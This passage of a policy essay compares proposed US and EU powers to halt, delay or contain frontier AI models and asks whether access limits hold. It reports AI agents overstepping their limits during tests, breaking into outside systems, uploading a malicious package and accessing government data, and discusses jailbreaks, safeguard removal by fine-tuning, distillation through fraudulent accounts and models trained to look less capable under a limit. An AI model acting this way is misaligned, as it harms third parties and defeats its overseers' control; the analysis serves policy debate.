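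| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Commerce Secretary | The Homeland Security Secretary | The European Commission |
| Ground | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident, such as loss of control | Action is necessary and appropriate |
| Time limit | 45 days, then 90 days at a time | None in the text | None in the text |
| Highest penalty | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

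Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The first order would be provisional and need only a preliminary judgment. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger was too imminent.

Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on day 0. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must rule within 30 days of the request. If the developer asks on day 1, it gets a ruling by day 31, and the provisional order lapses by day 38 unless a final order replaces it. If the developer doesn't ask for a hearing, the provisional order can last until day 45. A final order lasts up to 90 days, so the two orders together can last up to 135 days. The Secretary needs a new written finding to renew the final order.

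At the hearing, the Secretary has to show the developer the evidence and prove that it is adequate. If the Secretary does nothing, the order lapses. But courts generally cannot review a provisional order until a final one replaces it, so a company could lose its main product for more than six weeks before a judge can review the decision.

The June shutdown of Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so the bill's time limits would not have shortened it. But the bill would have required Lutnick to describe the danger and state what Anthropic must do to end the order. He would also have needed grounds to think that Fable 5 could contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Anthropic could have replied that other models offered the same help. That might have defeated a claim that the help was "not publicly available", although under the bill's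 separate exception for public information, information found only in another model does not count as public.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), this procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could not then use export controls for that purpose, but it might still use them if it gave a different reason, such as the danger from foreign military intelligence.

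An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would also cover modified versions of the model and, unless the order exempted them, later models trained largely on its outputs. This would stop a developer from evading a recall by distilling a replacement, but would do little about a foreign company that had copied the model independently. The Secretary could limit the order to certain users, purposes or ways of access, so the same law could produce either a deployment restriction or a ban on all use.

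The Kill Switch Act would require companies to build the means to suspend accounts, cut off users or shut a model down. After a covered incident, the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, could order a company to use these controls. The company would have 48 hours to petition for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would fail. The company could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

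This default is the opposite of the FRONTIER Act's, under which a provisional order ends if the Secretary does not act. Each default suits its purpose to some extent. A system that has escaped its operators' control should not come back online because an official missed a deadline. But without an expiry date, the government has less reason to return a model once the danger has passed.

Amazon's jailbreak report would probably not have met the Kill Switch Act's conditions, because the researchers had found a weakness but no model had caused serious harm or escaped control. The July break-in at Hugging Face is a harder case because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models were undergoing an internal evaluation at the time of the break-in, and that the lawmakers released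 the bill days later. Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agent reached another company's systems, but Congress would do better to settle the question in the bill itself.

The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power to restrict models, provided the government discloses its use of the power and courts and Congress can overturn any restriction. It regards both House bills as early attempts. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse.

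The European Commission can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. It can evaluate the model first, and may start a structured dialogue in which the provider offers safety commitments that the Commission then makes binding. The provider does not have to wait for this before launching. The model stays on the market unless the Commission acts, so the power works mainly as a recall.

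### Why act before release

The best argument for stopping a model before release is that recalling it later may not restore the earlier situation, and a recall cannot reach downloaded copies of open weights. Lawmakers also tend to react late. Congress passed the Dodd–Frank financial reforms in 2010, after unemployment had peaked at 10%. A similar delay after the release of a model that could help start a pandemic might do far more harm.

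A simple calculation shows when waiting makes sense. Suppose a review takes *m* months, and each month of delay costs the public benefits worth *b*. The model has a dangerous flaw with probability *p*, the review finds and fixes such a flaw with probability *d*, and releasing it would cause irreversible harm *H*. The review is worth its cost if

p × d × H > b × m.

If a model is worth $1 billion a month and has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous flaw, a one-month review with a 50% chance of finding the flaw is justified only if the flaw would cause more than $200 billion in harm ($1 billion ÷ 0.005). These figures are guesses, but they show why the type of release matters. The harm from a hosted model mostly occurs before the developer withdraws it, whereas the harm from open weights includes whatever people do with their copies for years afterwards, so a review is much easier to justify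 for open weights. If an approval rule has no deadline, the length of the delay is also uncertain, and even a serious risk may not justify a long enough delay.

Supporters also want the developer to carry the burden of proof. The developer knows how it trained the model and has tested it the most, while officials may see it for only a few weeks. The developer also profits from the launch. Drug companies have to produce evidence for the same reasons. If officials must prove danger instead, a developer may leave them with less evidence by investigating less. In June, Anthropic complained that the government had given only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Under an approval rule, Anthropic would have had to present its own evidence before the launch, and the two sides could have debated it before anyone depended on Fable 5.

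Finally, if everyone has to wait, there is no list of approved users that someone could cheat their way onto or abuse. A criminal could not use a borrowed passport to get around a 30-day wait, and Anthropic would not need to know its customers' nationalities. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election while excluding the Democratic National Committee. If both had to wait for the same release, neither would gain an advantage.

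A fixed window fits this argument better than approval does. Under approval, officials would no longer choose which users get a model, but they could still favor some developers by holding back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. The James Madison Institute fears that they would demand political concessions, such as asking a developer to explain why its model disagrees with federal policy. However, the window in Executive Order 14409 leads to a release to trusted partners whom the government helps select, so it still creates a list of chosen users.

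### Safeguards that nobody can prove unbreakable

Opponents reply that no developer could meet a strict burden of proof. Fable 5 passed its bug bounty before launch, yet Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards. An authority that refused to approve any model that somebody might jailbreak would never approve one.

The problem is partly statistical. Suppose testers make 1,000 independent attempts to break a safeguard and all of them fail. The true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level, since

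1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003.

If the public then makes a million similar attempts, about 3,000 could succeed. Real attackers also learn from one another, so the number might be higher. More testing lowers the limit but never brings it to zero.

This is a strong objection to demanding perfect safeguards, but an approval rule can require less. Drug regulators approve medicines with known side effects when the benefits are large enough. The FRONTIER Act similarly defines acceptable protection as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An authority could require a set level of resistance to each kind of attack, as China does with refusal rates, and ask how quickly the developer would detect and repair a failure. The Commerce Department accepted imperfect safeguards when it let Fable 5 return with a new classifier.

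The answer works less well for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards. The developer would have to show that the model was acceptably safe without them, either because it lacked the dangerous ability or because it added little to what attackers already had. That test is demanding for the strongest models, but it is possible to pass, and reviewers could base it on what the model can do instead of trying to predict every jailbreak.

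## The case for enforcement after release, and the case for control before it

Access tiers and delays both take effect around the day a developer releases a model. Some critics would rather let companies release widely and have governments act when somebody causes harm. Others argue that controls at release come too late, because a model can do damage while only its developer's staff are using it.

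### Acting when harm occurs

Suppose a criminal uses a hosted model to break into a hospital's network and demands a ransom. If enforcement after release works as its supporters hope, the provider detects the attack, closes the account, keeps the records and reports the incident to a regulator. Police use the records to charge the criminal with hacking and extortion under existing laws. The hospital can sue the developer if careless safeguards contributed to the attack, and other hospitals can fix the flaw the attacker used once they hear about it. Nobody had to approve the model or its customers beforehand, so people with legitimate uses for it had access from the day of release.

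Parts of this system already exist. The American law firm McGuireWoods notes in *The Great American AI Act* (2026) that regulators and prosecutors still rely heavily on existing fraud, disclosure and misconduct laws for wrongdoing that involves AI. They can also draw on new evidence, such as prompts, model outputs and a company's internal test records. A transcript of someone asking a model for help with a ransom note is better proof of intent than most hackers leave behind. But the provider has that transcript only if the model ran on its servers, and even with it, the police may be unable to reach a criminal abroad.

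*Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for the most powerful models. California's law leaves developers to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents this approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts early may entrench rules that don't work, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious risks. Disclosure at least gives lawmakers better information while they decide.

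The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June, also relies on disclosure instead of approval before deployment, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, lists outside audits and court injunctions among the draft's other measures, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million a day.

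Enforcement after release depends heavily on reporting, because nobody can enforce a law against a company for an incident that only the company knows about. For example, an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

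### Distrust of a powerful agency

OpenAI took part in the government-run preview of GPT-5.6 in June but said that such a process should not become the long-term default. The White House has often taken the same position, despite its own order against Fable 5 that month. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the administration told Congress in a policy framework earlier in the year to "not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing regulators and industry standards. In September, the vice president again expressed a preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

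Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, has reasonably objected to giving an agency so much power. Officials who can block any model can also hold one back because they dislike its maker or its answers, and the company will find it hard to show what the public lost. The June order, which Anthropic said came without specific details, is a fair example of this danger. By contrast, a court hearing a damages claim can examine an actual injury and evidence from both sides.

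A narrower power would answer part of the objection. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), Anthropic has drafted a bill that would let the government block a release only if the model posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Cruz wanted a bill too, and was negotiating one with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on 29 September that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the November election.

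### The White House accord of 29 September

On the day of that report, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump has told federal agencies to use for AI.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

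1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should make sure that its models do not hack into systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
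4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord's first layer applies during training, which a rule about customers or release dates would not cover. The accord's weakness is that it creates no legal requirement. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

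A New York Times report, also from 29 September, gave some reason to doubt self-policing. OpenAI executives had reportedly dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule (cited in Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). An outside auditor has no launch date to meet and might have taken such warnings more seriously. But the company chooses and pays the auditor, and under the accord no regulator can fine a board that ignores the findings. Ordinary fraud law may apply if the company falsely tells investors that it has kept its promises.

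The government has since put some pressure on developers to carry out the third layer. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). In September, California passed laws to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. These laws could make the audits more useful, because the accord's promise of an independent auditor means little if anyone can claim the title.

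### Wide use as a way of finding faults

Supporters of broad release argue that the public will find a model's faults much faster than a closed review can. Suppose a fault appears in one session out of every 100,000. Reviewers who run 1,000 ordinary sessions have only about a 1% chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.99999^1000 ≈ 0.01.

If the public runs a million sessions on the first day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 sessions will appear about ten times. Users also know things that reviewers don't. A nurse may notice a dangerous error about drug doses that a software engineer would miss.

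Fable 5 provides some support for this, since Amazon's researchers had found a way past its safeguards by the third day after launch, despite a long bug bounty beforehand. But skilled reviewers do better than the calculation suggests, because they look for serious faults rather than finding them by chance.

The argument also assumes that whoever finds the fault reports it. If one of the ten people who see it is a criminal and the other nine think nothing of it, the developer still doesn't know about it. Monitoring and rewards for reports help, and they work best when the model is hosted and the fault does limited damage the first few times.

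### Who pays, and for what

A developer that must pay for the harm its model causes has a reason to prevent even harm that no regulator has thought of. Proposals for *liability*, the legal duty to pay, differ in what the victim would have to prove. The Senate draft that Stan describes contains a duty of care for AI companies, under which a victim would normally have to show that the company failed to take reasonable precautions. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft from December, would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Under that wording, a company hacked by an AI agent could apparently recover its losses without proving that the developer was careless.

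The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm as the backstop to mandatory testing, and as the hardest part to define. It opposes a blanket *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a company from lawsuits if it has followed set procedures. With a safe harbour, a developer that passed every required test would have little financial reason to look for dangers the tests missed.

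One advantage of liability over access rules and delays is that it doesn't depend on a release. Hugging Face could bring much the same claim over the July break-in whether OpenAI had sold the model to millions of people or kept it in a laboratory. Plaintiffs can also sue to prevent future harm. Florida has sought to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. If a court agreed, it would be imposing control before release.

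Liability works less well when the harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. But the developer cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only 1% of $100 billion, or $1 billion. The other $4 billion would fall on other people, so a company that considered only money would spend no more than $1 billion to remove the risk. Compulsory insurance would raise the limit on what could be paid, but no insurer could cover the damage from a pandemic.

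Compensation also does nothing for people who have died, and victims can't get it unless they know whom to sue. The hospital in the earlier example may never find out which model its attacker used. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat and a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, summarized this reply in September in a quote that Common Dreams used as its headline, *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026).

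Supporters of enforcement after release also answer that stronger defences reduce the damage whoever causes it and whichever model they use. After new disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic about cryptography, the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action in December to upgrade cryptography standards. Such an upgrade protects against a foreign laboratory that finds the same weaknesses, which no rule on American releases could do. But it takes time to install, and biology has few equivalent defences. Enforcement after release therefore seems a good main tool for fraud and ordinary hacking, where incidents are frequent and limited and a court can assess the damages, but it is a poor one for rare disasters.

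### Damage before anyone outside has access

The opposite camp cites incidents in 2026 in which companies' own tests went wrong. Anthropic disclosed four cases between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal the behaviour, but judged it misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly.

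Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into or probed government websites in the United States and Australia. Nextgov reported that the agents accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and tried to hack an Education Department site.

A rule on releases would not have prevented the damage, because no customer caused it. The same was true of the July break-in at Hugging Face.

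The cases are weaker evidence for some kinds of advance control than they first appear, because the models did the damage while companies were testing how dangerous they were. A law that required more tests could lead to more such incidents. The most direct remedy is better *containment*, which means running a model where it cannot reach outside systems. A government could require that without reviewing any release.

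OpenAI moved in that direction after a research model gained limited internet access. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), though Lau and colleagues put the start of the training pause at 25 September. Frontier training at OpenAI now runs without live internet access, and the company continually tests the containment with its strongest models. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. An agent that issues one command a second could issue 35 in that time, but it will probably take longer for anyone to notice a problem and give the order.

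OpenAI also now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, and another before release. These reviews make a government check before staff use more plausible, because the companies already treat staff access as a separate decision. They also show that companies can introduce such checks without a law requiring them, though they can drop them too.

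### A model that helps to build the next one

A company can also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research. Suppose a government delays the release of model A by 90 days, and the developer's staff use A during the delay to write code and run experiments for model B. By the time the public gets A, the company may have a much better model that no outsider has tested. The delay has kept A from customers without slowing the work that worries this camp most, and it may have widened the gap between what the company can do and what officials know about.

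The extreme case is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI fully automates AI research and each model builds a better successor. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Ziosi, who mostly defends California's disclosure system, accepts that the state will have to respond to this new problem. Incident reports describe things that have gone wrong, so a company could automate most of its research without having any incident to report.

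OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. That protected the public from any harm that could have come from customers using it. But withholding a model does not by itself stop the developer from using it for research, so some legislators now want to regulate internal deployment directly.

### The SAFE AI Act

The most ambitious attempt is the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. Representatives Beyer, Sara Jacobs (a California Democrat) and Celeste Maloy (a Utah Republican) published an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that AI developers should not police themselves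 when their models have escaped from tests and broken into other companies' systems. Maloy wants developers to show that "they've done their homework" before wide use. The bill would set a minimum and let states go further.

Hashim and colleagues consider one of three current bills the strongest. Under it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The other two bills rely on independent organisations for testing.

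If the act had been in force in February, government evaluators would have had to test Mythos Preview before Anthropic gave it to staff on the 24th. They would have learned of its hacking skills at least six weeks before the public did. Executive Order 14409 sets the period of government access by counting back from the release to trusted partners, so staff may already have been using the model for months when that access begins.

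The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, require a company to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could instead limit the inputs to development, and it could require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. One argument for bounding the rate of growth is that if a company's models improve faster than evaluators can design tests for them, every review describes a model that the company has already replaced.

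The main weakness Hashim and colleagues identify is timing. The Secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the draft act would not take effect for 18 months. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, the public could download the equivalent of today's best models about a year before the rules applied. The draft also has only one Republican sponsor, and in September Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills.

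### Agreeing on limits, and measuring them

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), the limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

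A limit needs a measure. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *perplexity*, which describes how well a model predicts text. For a text of N words or word fragments, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th fragment before seeing it. A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. If it improves and gives the correct fragment a probability of 1/4, its perplexity falls to 4. The measure is cheap to calculate and yields a single number, so a rule could say that no developer may go below a certain perplexity without showing stronger safeguards.

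Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Under a limit, a developer would want its model to look less capable than it is, and could perhaps train the model to predict the test text badly without losing its useful skills. Kaplan also thought the measure would push companies towards more *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries tasks and training rewards its successes. That can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity could redirect progress without slowing it.

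This is a serious problem for using perplexity as the only measure. Limits on inputs, which the SAFE AI Act would allow, are easier to check because officials can count chips and hours. But if a rule let training compute double each year, and better methods halved the compute needed for a given result in the same year, effective compute could still grow fourfold. Tests of what models can do, such as breaking into a practice network or completing a research project, measure what matters more directly. They are slower and more expensive to run, and evaluators have to keep replacing them as models improve. A workable limit would probably combine several measures and give the most weight to tests of dangerous skills.

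A private agreement also carries legal risk. After Amodei and Altman made their pledges in September, four paying subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. If Congress or a regulator set the limits, the companies would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with their competitors.

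### Letting outsiders into the company

Enforcing rules on internal deployment requires far more access than enforcing rules on release. An official can check a release date on the company's website, but an inspector would need to see unreleased systems and internal records to check whether staff are using an untested model or how quickly the next one is improving. Companies can reasonably fear that their methods will leak to competitors or foreign spies, and the public may fear that officials will use what they learn to pressure a company they dislike.

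Some companies have already accepted much of this access voluntarily. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compares them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but cannot veto the reports. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced similar agreements with METR and three other organisations, each within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can ask the organisations to delay publication.

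These arrangements are only weeks old, but they weaken the claim that outsiders cannot work inside a frontier developer without endangering its secrets. They cannot fully replace access required by law, because a company that grants access voluntarily can narrow it when the findings become embarrassing. Government evaluators would be harder to remove, but they would need strict limits on what they could share with other agencies, and companies would need a way to file complaints.

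They would also have to be skilled enough to understand systems that nobody outside the company has seen. If each of the roughly five frontier developers needed as many people as METR has at Anthropic, the government would have to find about 30. That is a small number for a federal agency, but the people who could do the job are the ones AI companies most want to hire.

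## Do limits on access hold?

An access limit holds only if the people it excludes cannot get the same ability another way. The cases for access tiers and for country limits both depend on this. People can get around a limit in seven main ways.

| Route | What happens | Does it need a running service? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access | An outsider gets in through a partner, supplier or employee | Yes |
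| Resold or borrowed account | An account holder lets somebody else use it | Yes |
| False identity | An excluded person signs up or passes vetting as someone else | Yes |
| Jailbreak | A user gets past the safeguards on the public version | Yes |
| Distillation | A rival trains its own model on the restricted model's answers | Yes, while it collects the answers |
| Theft of weights | Somebody copies the model file | No |
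| Open-weight rival | Another developer publishes an equally able model | No |

### The Mythos breach of April 2026

Outsiders got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*, relays Bloomberg's account of a handful of people in a private Discord chat, one of whom worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and information from an earlier leak at another company to guess where the model was. They were still using it when Bloomberg published the story two weeks later.

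According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg's source supported the account of the breach with screenshots and a live demonstration, and said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems. This is fairly strong evidence that the breach happened, though only the anonymous source's word supports the claim that it was harmless.

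David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people probably had access across the roughly 40 companies in the programme. Suppose 3,000 people could use the model and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of letting an outsider in. The chance of at least one leak would be

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95.

If access were limited to 40 people instead of 40 companies, the risk would be about 4%. The number of approved organisations is therefore a poor measure of the risk unless each has a limit on users, as Anthropic's higher tiers now do.

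Lindner also concluded that if a random online group could get in, China already had. That is a guess, since the online group started with a contractor's access. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House's suspicion about a China-linked group included a fear that the group would distil Mythos, but this too comes from a single unnamed source.

### Accounts in other people's names

Most evasion of access limits uses ordinary methods. For example, someone in an excluded country can pay a reseller with accounts in countries the provider serves. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, which it does not offer in China. In one case, a reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

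Those figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Few of the accounts would have looked odd individually, so Anthropic had to find patterns across them. Ansari lists spreading requests over many accounts among the main threats from users.

OpenAI, which does not serve China either, said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. Some of the accounts appeared to be linked to Chinese government bodies. Both companies can count only the violations they detect, so a rise in bans could mean that evasion is growing or that detection is improving.

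Most of the accounts in Anthropic's report also required little proof of identity. The higher tiers require passports and company records, which should stop most resellers, but states are more capable than resellers. In June 2025 US prosecutors said that North Korean IT workers had used stolen or fake identities to get jobs at more than 100 American companies. Those employers had usually interviewed the workers and then dealt with them for months. A document check and a selfie are probably no harder to pass than that, and a worker placed inside a trusted partner would not need to pass Anthropic's vetting.

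A provider can still limit the damage after someone gets past its access restrictions. In 2025, Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Claude in an operation against about thirty targets, telling it that they worked for a legitimate security firm. A vetting programme would have required evidence of this. Anthropic's monitoring detected the operation in mid-September, and the company cut it short by closing accounts during a ten-day investigation. The hackers had already broken into a small number of the targets.

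### Jailbreaks and distillation

With paired models such as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the restriction is only as strong as the public version's safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) said in December 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. But jailbreaks were getting harder to find. Experts needed 10 minutes to get past one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

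Anthropic ran a public test of its classifiers in February 2025, in which 339 people tried to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Four of them, just over 1%, got answers to all eight, and one used a universal jailbreak. The entrants were probably much better at this than ordinary users, but a public model has millions of users. Safeguards of this quality should stop most novices, unless an expert shares a working jailbreak before the provider blocks it.

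Letting customers *fine-tune* a model (train it further on their own examples) gives them another way to weaken its safeguards. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers removed a closed model's protections through its developer's fine-tuning service. They note that the developer could detect this and revoke access.

Distillation differs from a jailbreak because its results remain after the account is closed. According to Anthropic, the three Chinese developers targeted Claude's skills in reasoning, coding and using tools. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Closing the accounts stopped the collection, but the companies' own models kept what they had already learned.

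It is hard to say how much distillation helped those companies, because they also employ capable researchers and Anthropic competes with them. Millions of requests would stand out much more in a restricted programme of 75-user organisations than among the customers of a public service, so a small tier is probably good protection against distillation, even if a few outsiders get access.

### Leaked and stolen weights

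In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone put them on a file-sharing network. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. In both cases, the leak seems to have come from someone who had permission to hold the model.

Hosted tiers avoid this problem because partners never receive the file. A thief would have to break into the developer or its cloud company, or recruit an employee. In a 2024 study, the think tank RAND identified 38 ways to attack model weights and judged that protecting them against the most capable states would take years of work, probably with help from national security agencies. A successful theft would be worse than the Mythos breach because the developer could not cut off the thief's access.

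### How far open weights trail

The last route requires no rule-breaking, since a rival can publish an equally able model. The time this takes is the *open-weight lag*, and it limits how long any restriction can keep an ability from the public.

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI measured the lag in hacking skills. It gave models 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, with five attempts at each. The Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months before it. AISI also tested models on *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that they must break into without human help. On one, a corporate network where an attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI therefore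 put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

GLM-5.2 could not match Mythos Preview. AISI warned that this result did not predict whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump, and one did a few months later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Moonshot's newest model equalled Mythos 5 on three new ranges with stronger defences, though neither model completed the hardest range. AISI did not need a jailbreak, because Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that each successful attack cost about $42.

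Anthropic gave its partners Mythos 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot published the Kimi weights 148 days later, on 4 November. Kimi was already available through Moonshot's own service in October. For the hacking skills that these ranges test, restricting Mythos 5 delayed public access to an equivalent model by about five months.

Other measurements use broader tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a general index. It found an average lag of four months on this index between January and May 2026. An earlier study, listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, put the lag at about three months in October 2025. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report six to seven months on a version of the index limited to cybersecurity, though some of its scores rest on only a few tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*,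 used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found that the best open model was three months behind in December.

| Date | Source | Measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Most of 2025 | AISI | Hacking | 6–10 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General ability | 4 months on average |
| July 2026 | AISI | Hacking | 4–7 months |
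| October 2026 | Mantell and Stewart | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | General ability | 2 months at release, 3 months by 3 December |
| December 2026 | AISI | Hacking, against Mythos 5 | About 5 months |

The estimates disagree partly because they use different dates. AISI's July estimate compares the release dates of two similar models, so it never changes for that pair. Epoch's October figure counts back from the present, so it grows each day until a better open model appears. Raschka gives both kinds of figure, which is why the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 64 days to 93 in a month although the model did not change.

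The subject of the test makes a bigger difference. By Raschka's measure, the earlier Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. But when American and British government testers examined its hacking skills in July, it scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A general index would have made a tier for hacking tools look much less useful than it was. AISI's figures are the best ones for judging cyber restrictions, but they aren't reliable evidence about biology, which AISI did not test.

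Access limits hold for only four to seven months on any one ability, but a restricted tier can last much longer if developers keep adding newer models to it. The people it excludes then stay several months behind. That lag depends on companies such as Moonshot continuing to publish their best weights, which they could stop doing at any time.

### The record of a restricted medicine

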